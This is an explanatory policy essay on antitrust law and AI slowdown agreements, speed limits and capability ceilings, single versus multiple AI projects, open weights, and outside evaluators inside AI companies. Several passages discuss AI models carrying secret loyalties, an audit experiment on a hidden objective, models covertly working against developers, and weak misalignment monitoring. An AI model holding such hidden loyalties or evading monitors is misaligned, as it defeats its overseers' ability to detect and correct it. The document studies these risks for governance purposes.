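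Proving harm may be just as difficult. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies slowed down and that subscribers would otherwise have had better models. But even a weak case can frighten companies, because successful plaintiffs receive three times their losses. Suppose a jury found that a slowdown had made a subscription worth $2 less a month to ten million people for a year. Their losses would be $240 million, and the award would be $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. Felstead expects the prospect of years in court to discourage cooperation that a judge might eventually have allowed.

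The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it dismisses the suit because the plaintiffs have not shown an agreement, the ruling will do little to settle whether a real agreement to slow down would be legal.

### The campaign for an exemption

Congress can exempt specified kinds of agreement between rivals from antitrust liability. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, well before Amodei's essay made the subject prominent. The exemption had not become law when the consumers sued, and there is no sign that Congress has enacted one since.

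The companies have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their businesses from competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the companies' sincerity because they wanted more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

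A company can sincerely want both a safety law and an antitrust exemption. If it expected Congress to take years over the law, it might want permission to coordinate with its rivals in the meantime. But an exemption could make the law less likely, since legislators might decide that the companies were already dealing with the problem.

Critics of Big Tech distrust the request for an exemption, which the summary of Hanley and Rao (2026) in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* calls "a ruse". But Hanley and Rao do not oppose all talks between the companies, since the same summary promises a way to structure safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington.

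Antitrust specialists are sceptical for more technical reasons. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a politically mixed panel of experts and published their anonymous answers on 17 November. Almost none wanted Congress to create a special antitrust exemption. The most common view was that existing law can distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion, but that companies need guidance on the difference. The panel was not a representative sample, but its opposition to an exemption is notable because the Chamber is the country's largest business lobby.

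One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, steel companies were worried that a new electrical safety code would approve plastic pipes for wiring, which competed with their steel ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the plastic pipes, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that the steel companies could be liable. Large AI companies could similarly write a safety standard that their own models met but smaller rivals' models or open-weight models did not.

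Another expert on the Chamber's panel objected to weighing safety against competition. This expert wrote that the Professional Engineers ruling arguably forbids it and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it. The expert also warned that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse for restricting competition, other industries would ask them to accept jobs or national pride as excuses too. The expert still favoured guidance, because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

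Guidance would be quick, but it would not have prevented the consumers' lawsuit. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan, but the letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. Felstead suggested in an earlier Lawfare article that new guidelines could state that the agencies will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would make joint research safer for the companies, but an agreement to stop selling something would still be risky.

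Congress could keep a new antitrust exemption narrow by modelling it on existing ones. A 2015 law allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability, but did not let them fix prices or divide up markets. The Defense Production Act goes further by protecting rivals that coordinate under an agreement the government sponsors and supervises. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar exemption for AI companies could require officials to attend the meetings, publish the limits and end the protection after a year or two. The companies would have a defence only while they followed a plan that outsiders could inspect.

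Even a good American antitrust exemption would protect companies only from American law. The European Commission enforces its own competition law against foreign companies that do business in Europe, so Google and OpenAI might still have to defend the same agreement there.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects to the companies making this decision at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and thinks Amodei is sincere. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone its stock market listing. Karpf thinks all three parts of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

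He would rather regulators used the powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025 and has said the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Liability would make careless companies pay for that harm without requiring any agreement between companies. But like other laws that apply only after harm is done, it would do little to deter a coup.

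Amodei moved closer to Karpf's position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, which proposes legislation on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and the speed of progress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His reason is that one uncooperative company can endanger the public even if most companies behave well.

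This answers Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, but not the charge that he wants rules that suit Anthropic. The company had already adopted several of the measures he wants to make compulsory, so complying would cost it less than it would cost its rivals. That is a reason to examine the details of the rules closely, though a rule can benefit both the public and the company that proposed it.

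Safety researchers have their own reason to be wary of companies jointly setting the pace of AI development. Tom Davidson thinks arms manufacturers have been unable to stage coups partly because several of them would have to conspire. An exemption that let the heads of the leading AI companies meet regularly in private would make such a conspiracy easier to organise. Public meetings and published limits would reduce this danger, and an antitrust authority would want them too.

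### Speed limits and ceilings

Amodei's November essay proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. Under one version, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day waiting period for its own models. It had also delayed the start of its next training run from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

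A fixed wait after each generation of AI slows a company more when progress is fast. Suppose an automated company would otherwise produce eight generations in four months. Waiting 14 days after each would add 112 days and almost double the total. If the company produced only two generations in that time, the wait would add 28 days. The rule would therefore slow the sudden acceleration that Davidson fears more than it would slow ordinary progress, provided the company could not avoid it by calling each new generation a minor update.

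Amodei also wants legislation to moderate the rate of progress across the whole industry. That would not by itself help companies that are behind. Suppose again that capability doubles every three months and that the leader is six months ahead, so its best system is four times as capable as its rival's. If a speed limit makes each doubling take six months, the leader's system is still four times as capable, but the rival now needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's present level.

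A ceiling has the opposite effect. If neither company may go beyond twice the leader's present level, the leader reaches that level in three months and has to stop, and its rival catches up at nine months. For anyone worried about one company having a large capability lead, the choice between a speed limit and a ceiling may matter more than how much either slows the industry.

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on these limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would therefore rise over time, and a rival would catch up only while the leader was waiting to pass one.

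Any limit needs a way of measuring capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, so a lower number means better predictions. The measure is precise, and outsiders could check it if they had access to the model.

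Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could become far more dangerous while staying under the limit.

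The two companies were therefore discussing a common limit in public while a lawsuit accused them of having agreed to one. Customers, regulators and critics can also see published figures, unlike a cartel's private reports. But if the companies adopted OpenAI's proposal by agreement, they would be promising not to improve their products beyond a certain level, and Felstead's warning would apply to them directly.

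Any limit the companies agreed on would have to cover the models they use internally. If it covered only public releases, each company could keep improving its unreleased systems. The models available to the public would improve more slowly, and a few insiders would have an even greater advantage over everyone else.

### Why a legal mandate would largely remove the conflict

If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain level of capability, the companies would not need an agreement. Felstead notes that complying with a binding legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy. The law could also require the features that make a voluntary agreement look like collusion, such as notifying rivals, submitting to inspection and paying a penalty for cheating. A legal requirement is the strongest version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, and the only one that binds unwilling companies.

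The companies may also campaign for such a law together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that rivals do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government to pass a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Amodei and Altman are therefore on much safer legal ground asking Congress to limit the pace of AI development than agreeing on a limit themselves.

To protect the companies from antitrust law, the government would have to make the slowdown a legal requirement. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity. A statement of support from the White House would give AI companies similarly weak protection. A mandate would also cover only what it required, so companies that used their compliance meetings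 to discuss prices would still be breaking the law.

The prospects for such a law improved in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027, and their Senate leaders have called AI a top priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Amodei's five principles are only an outline, and Congress would still have to decide what to measure and where to set the limits.

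A law would not bind companies in China either. Amodei wants to combine it with tighter controls on chip exports, blocking Chinese use of foreign data centres and better protection against theft, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. The more they slow down, the more the plan depends on these measures working.

A mandate also gives the government power over the companies, and the government may be the greater danger. Amodei wants officials to be able to stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. As with antitrust cases, a president could use that power selectively against companies that refused to help him. Fortune reported that the Trump administration had already restricted frontier models in the summer of 2026, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay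 the full release of one of its own.

Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. To protect against a president who wanted obedient AI, the process would need published limits that applied to every developer, including the government's own projects. Courts would also need to be able to quickly overturn a decision to favour one developer.

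## Is it safer to put the most capable AI under one authority or to spread it widely?

A government that can forbid companies to train a model is close to running frontier AI itself. Some safety researchers want it to gather all frontier development into a single project. Others would rather keep several companies competing, or release the most capable models as open weights so that nobody has sole access to them. A single project would probably do the most to keep dangerous models away from criminals. Whether it would make a coup more likely depends on how often rivals would otherwise stop one, and there is little evidence about that.

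### Why one project might be safer

Companies that fear their rivals have a reason to cut corners on safety, and a single western project would have no western rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that the safety benefit of a single project might be smaller than it seems. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also make companies more careful, because they may look for faults in each other's systems or publish safety research to seem more responsible.

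The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling every western company's chips could speed up American development, and that might make it safer. With a lead of a year instead of three months, the project could pause as its AI approached superintelligence without falling behind. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan. The project might also be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had presented it to the public as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause even with a comfortable lead.

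Supporters of a single project also worry about theft. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that a start-up is not equipped to run the country's most important defence project. He thinks companies cannot resist all-out espionage without the government's help. He expects the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) under US government control, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

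Forethought accepts that a single project would have fewer security systems that might fail, and that it could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be harder to stop. The government could also protect several companies without merging them. A merger would therefore do more to keep models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive.

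### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes the most general argument for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mildly harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

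Atomic bombs are his main example. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because physicists elsewhere would have rediscovered it. They also could not have removed all the world's glass and metal.

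The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

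- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal
- the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake
- people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Bostrom doubts that anyone can change human motives enough to help, so he concentrates on policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones whose recordings AI checks for suspicious behaviour. If this cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1% of world GDP.

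An open-weight model that let anyone make a weapon capable of killing millions would be what Bostrom calls a black ball, and nobody could recall it once people had copied it. A single project could keep the weights of such a model private and let the public use only its harmless abilities. Bostrom proposes something similar for biology, where a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines.

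Some people also apply the urn metaphor to AI projects, arguing that if each new system might be disastrous, more projects mean more draws. But the number of draws depends on how many systems developers train, and one large project could train as many as five small ones.

The hypothesis supports a single project less strongly than advocates of one might like. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, "it could be game over for political progress". And he notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower strong enough to impose order on everyone else would be sufficient. Safety researchers who fear that a small group could have sole control of superintelligence would regard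 that as close to the outcome they fear.

### A national design and an international one

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) proposes a national project that would move quickly, because the paper regards Chinese laboratories as serious competitors. It acknowledges that superintelligence would concentrate power as never before, and that traditional checks and balances were not designed for this. It therefore proposes controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked.

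Controlling the most capable AI the way the United States controls nuclear weapons would restrain a rogue scientist or general but not a president, who may be more likely to try to seize power. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the officers below confirm that the order is genuine without having to agree with it.

Public control also appeals to people whose main complaint is about the companies. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic (Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). They point out that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI in humanity's interest, and argue that market incentives then co-opted them. Under public ownership, the models could serve democratic values instead of profits. Voters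 would gain some say over AI, but only as long as they could remove the government that owned it. Nationalisation would also end refusals like the one Anthropic gave the Pentagon.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, sets out a detailed international alternative in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the central idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

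MacAskill's draft has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they help make chips. Members would ban training frontier AI outside the project. The project would pay one or more existing companies to build the AI.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree, and the others could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it.

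MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project once it has AGI. Half the data centres would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt each model's parameters and divide them among the founders, so that six founders would have to agree to unlock the model.

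These safeguards have gaps. The project has to decrypt a model to run it, so dividing the parameters protects a stored copy better than one in use. A president willing to break the treaty could also send troops to disconnect the switches at the American data centres. The allies could then shut down their half, which would hurt the president's project but might not stop it.

It is also unclear why the United States would agree to join. MacAskill thinks the country would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips, and that the other countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. He admits such threats are far from likely today but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. He also concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access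 and a share of the equity, but most would have little say in the project.

### The rivals a single project would remove

The main objection to both designs is that rivals restrain whoever leads. Forethought argues that a single western project could more easily keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would force it to sell them. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover a secret loyalty or have a reason to expose it. The project would also have closer ties to the president than any one of several companies would, since a president has limited time for each. *AI-enabled coups* later illustrated this argument with its story of Nathan Reeves and Project Prometheus.

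Laws could restore some of the benefits of competition. Congress could allow many companies to adapt a single AI project's models and sell access to them, or prohibit the project from lobbying and investing in the media. But the project would sell good products only because a rule required it, whereas companies in a competitive market must do so to survive. Forethought had seen no plan strong enough to stop such a project from ignoring the rules once it became powerful.

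Its best guess in 2024 was that centralising would be harmful overall because it concentrates power, though it called this very uncertain. It also argued that how well either arrangement was carried out mattered more than the number of projects. For example, a well-regulated group of companies could be safer than an unchecked government monopoly, but a well-designed monopoly could be safer than a reckless race.

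MacAskill, writing for the same organisation in 2026, tentatively prefers an international project to regulated private companies. He expects a monopoly to leave more time to deal with dangerous AI, and relies on allied governments to prevent abuse. He argues that each ally would demand checks because it would fear being dominated by the others, and that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators.

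The allied governments in MacAskill's project could vote against an open attempt by the United States to use the project for itself. A hidden loyalty in the models would be harder for them to find, because they would have banned their own companies from training such models and building the expertise needed to look for it. A rival company, by contrast, could inspect the leader's products with AI of similar ability. The project would therefore guard better against an open attempt by a president to misuse it than against a secret one by a project director.

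Rival companies are a good check only if they are independent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concluded from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that the government has far more leverage over private companies than people had realised. For instance, data centres need a great deal of electricity, and the government controls permits for new power stations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says there is no productive and predictable balance between AI companies and the state. If a president can pressure all the companies at once, five may offer little more resistance than one.

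### The argument that restriction itself concentrates power

Supporters of open weights think that even several companies are too few. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), a response to a proposal to license frontier models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. A law requiring safe models would therefore force companies to keep the full model to themselves and offer the public a restricted service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

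People with the full model would have a great advantage, because they could retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one. Howard argues that if AI became extremely powerful, these people could end up stronger than any state. Others would then try to steal the model, bribe someone for a copy or get a job where they could use it. The board that issued licences might become the most powerful group in the world and attract anyone who wanted power.

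Howard would instead regulate how people use AI. Anyone connecting it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks first. He compares open models to open-source software, which runs most websites and lets thousands of outsiders inspect it for faults.

Like the fear of coups, his argument concerns what insiders could do with a system that nobody else has. But he says that developing a model cannot do harm, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The distinction between developing and using a model is hard to maintain when companies use unreleased models to build the next ones.

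In a June 2026 thread quoted by Willison (2026), Howard suggested a way to limit such internal use. Howard does not want AI to slow down, but suggested that a company that says it does should stop using the top-ranked model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard thinks the frontier would then stop advancing. It might not, because a rival could use the model to overtake the leader, and the restriction would then pass to the rival. The rule would be better at keeping leads short than at stopping progress.

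The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more cautious case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Borrowing a term from nuclear policy, they call attempts to limit who can have powerful AI "nonproliferation", and argue that these leave society dependent on a few models. If thousands of products use one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them, just as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access needed to find such flaws. If someone stole or reproduced the model, the public would have no other defence ready.

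Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, by which they mean society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Most of their proposals, such as better protection for whistleblowers and early warning of attacks, would help whatever AI turns out to be. Open weights are an exception, because they accept that releasing models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and that no compromise completely avoids this conflict. They favour promoting open models cautiously and changing course if AI develops differently than they expect. But a change of course would affect only future models, because nobody can withdraw the ones already released.

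*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle way, in which developers release models whose risks society can manage and governments invest in public preparedness. That avoids treating every model alike, but somebody still has to decide which models are too dangerous, and Howard's worry about the licensing board would apply to them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski raised a similar objection to companies that make such decisions themselves. He wrote that the problem with a decision by Anthropic, which the company later reversed, was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make".

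### How far behind open models are, and who could misuse them

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that open models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. They conclude that restricting access gains a few months at most, and that governments should use that time to improve defences.

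A delay of a few months may be tolerable now but become dangerous if one company automates its research. In Tom Davidson's scenario, such a company makes three years' worth of progress in four months. If open models start six months behind and their developers continue at the old pace, they gain four months' worth of progress in that time, and the gap grows to 38 months. Open models would then be a poor defence against that company, unless their developers had also automated their research.

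Even if everyone had the same model, they would not be equally powerful, because a company with a million chips can run far more copies of it than a university with a few hundred. Many users would also have to rent computing from the cloud companies that critics want to restrain. But open weights would weaken those companies' market power, because customers could take a model to another provider.

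Attackers can use open models too, and no company can cut off their access. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might give attackers the advantage in cybersecurity for a while, and that restricting the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, and a 15-year-old could bring down major websites in the early years of the internet, before defences improved. At least at first, this counts against Howard's hope that wide access would make everyone safer.

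Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer better defences to restriction. They point out that automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, and that defenders benefited because the tools were free.

Cybercrime may be a poor guide to worse dangers. A company can repair a software flaw in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not the attacker used AI. Bostrom would accept that these controls help with some black balls, but they would fail against a weapon made from things that everyone already has. Some supporters of open software are also worried. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*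 calls open software one of humanity's most valuable public goods, and urges people to look for alternatives to regulation before the risks become extreme.

Suppose 20 million people can run a model that would help them make a biological weapon, and one in a million would use it to kill as many people as possible. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is that dangerous and impossible to deter. If each of the 20 attackers had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack would be about 18%. If better screening cut each attacker's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance would fall to about 2%. Apart from Bostrom's proportion, these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the case for open weights depends so much on the strength of society's defences.

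Open weights could also help a president who wanted obedient AI. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, and Howard accepts that this makes any built-in safety guarantee impossible. If every company refused to build a model that put the president's orders above the law, the government could take an open one and retrain it to comply. The model might be months out of date, but Davidson thinks a president would not need the best AI. Wide release therefore protects people better from a company that hoards its technology than from a government that already has an army.

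### One project or five

Invented numbers also help compare a single project with several. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of attempting a coup, and an attempt succeeds 80% of the time without rivals to resist it. A single project then carries a 1.6% risk of a successful coup (2% × 80%).

With five independent projects, the chance of at least one coup attempt is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If the other four projects reduce an attempt's chance of success to 10%, the risk of a successful coup is about 1%, and five projects are safer than one. If they reduce it only to 30%, the risk is about 2.9%, nearly double that of the single project. The two arrangements are equally risky if the chance of success is about 17%. These figures ignore the small chance that a second attempt succeeds after the first has failed.

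Rivals therefore need to defeat almost four out of five attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, just to make up for the extra projects that might try. Nobody knows whether they could. It would help to know how far apart the companies' unreleased models are, and how often one company's experts can find a loyalty that another has deliberately hidden. Researchers could test how well experts find hidden loyalties by planting some in models and asking rival teams to look for them. This would be less useful for learning whether a rival that found one would act in time, or how it could stop robots already in the streets.

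The 2% chance of an attempt may also depend on the number of projects. People are more likely to attempt something they expect to work, and a job controlling the world's only superintelligence would attract people who want power. If the chance of an attempt by a single project were 4%, its risk would be 3.2%, higher than both results for five projects. But a government might vet the head of one national project more carefully than shareholders vet five chief executives.

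The companies' independence matters even more. If the plotter is a president whom all five companies obey, there is one potential coup, not five, and no rival to resist it. Having several projects instead of one would then make little difference, and it would be more useful to know whether companies can refuse the government and survive. The Anthropic case suggests that they can, though it is still in the courts.

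The calculation also leaves out accidents and theft. Someone who thinks an AI race could easily end in human extinction might accept a higher risk of dictatorship to avoid that race. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its developers intend at below 10% and says higher estimates could reverse its conclusion.

Whatever the right estimates are, a government can merge several companies later, but it may never be able to break up a single project that has superintelligence, and it cannot recall open weights. That is a good reason to keep several companies while so much is unknown, provided the government can see how far ahead the leader is. If it waits until one company is three years ahead of the others, a merger would put that company in charge.

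## Which measures would address both worries?

Keeping several AI companies in business protects the public only if outsiders can find out what those companies have built and can stop them from misusing it. Critics of Big Tech and safety researchers both want that kind of oversight, so measures that provide it are the most likely to address both worries. Most of the measures now being tried give outsiders more information about the companies but rarely the power to stop misuse.

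### Where the two sets of proposals meet

*AI-enabled coups* recommends rules on how people may use AI and ways to enforce them. AI systems would follow the law, refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and stay out of party politics when they work for the government. Outside auditors would search models for secret loyalties. Different teams would control different stages of training, so a plotter would need accomplices in several teams. AI companies would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model to show whether anyone later altered it.

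The AI Now Institute's proposals outside competition law focus on the people AI already affects. Brennan and colleagues wrote for community organisers as well as policymakers. The institute wants workers to organise over how employers use AI. It also wants "zero-trust" regulation, which does not rely on companies' assurances and would ban the most harmful uses outright, limit the data companies may collect and require independent testing.

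| Measure | Safeguard against coups | AI Now's nearest proposal | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can object | Employees keep a say in AI development even after AI could replace them, and whistleblowers have legal protection | Workers organise and bargain over how employers use AI | Match: both preserve people's power to refuse |
| Limits on use | AI follows the law and does not serve a ruling party | The law bans the most harmful uses | Partly match: both could protect a president's opponents, but a harsh pay algorithm may be legal |
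| Outside testing | Auditors look for secret loyalties | Testers check companies' claims and the harm to users | Sound alike: a system can pass one test and fail the other |
| Data | No direct equivalent | The law limits what companies collect | Part, though less data would also hinder political surveillance |
| Access to advanced AI | Companies share it widely, or with several trusted bodies if it is dangerous | No direct equivalent | Part: critics expect wider use to bring the cloud companies more business |
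| Government purchasing | Armies buy AI from several independent suppliers | The public has a say in whether agencies use AI at all | Part: one side asks whom to buy from, the other whether to buy |

The two camps could most easily overlook their disagreement on outside testing, because they need different tests. The Dutch benefits algorithm treated claimants unfairly, but it would have passed an audit for secret loyalties because it had none. A test for fairness could likewise miss a secretly loyal system, which might treat every claimant fairly until a plotter needed it.

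The two kinds of tester would still need much the same legal powers, because both have to see how a company built its system. *AI-enabled coups* cites a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which teams searched a model for an objective its developers had hidden. Teams that could inspect the training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. A law that gave testers access to training data would therefore help both camps.

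### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators see the information that the public cannot, and report their conclusions.

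Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions. However, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can make them remove certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI's scheme is narrower. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

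NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a rule that matters for both worries. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. An engineer without that approval who suspected an executive of tampering with a model could not tell the evaluators privately. The article also quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She complained that only two of the four groups in the program seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

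Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

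Neither company has given evaluators the power to halt training or block a release. If a company refuses to show them something, they can only report that it refused. The right to report a refusal is still valuable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential to the arrangement.

Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. But a model with a secret loyalty ordered by the chief executive would be doing what the head of the company intended. Some of the same evidence, especially the training data, would help detect such a loyalty. But evaluators would have to treat the company's leaders as suspects, and those leaders have a great deal of influence over what evaluators can see.

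### What METR has been able to establish

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published on 20 October, shows what an outsider can and cannot check without inside access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but they could not search the company's records for evidence it had left out.

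Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, not because they trusted the company's safeguards or training, so this judgment could stop holding as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

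The internal version contained examples missing from the published report, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the company's comments did not change their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a right of veto makes published reviews hard to interpret, because the public might never learn about a vetoed one. In an earlier review, in 2025, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions on which METR's assessment depended.

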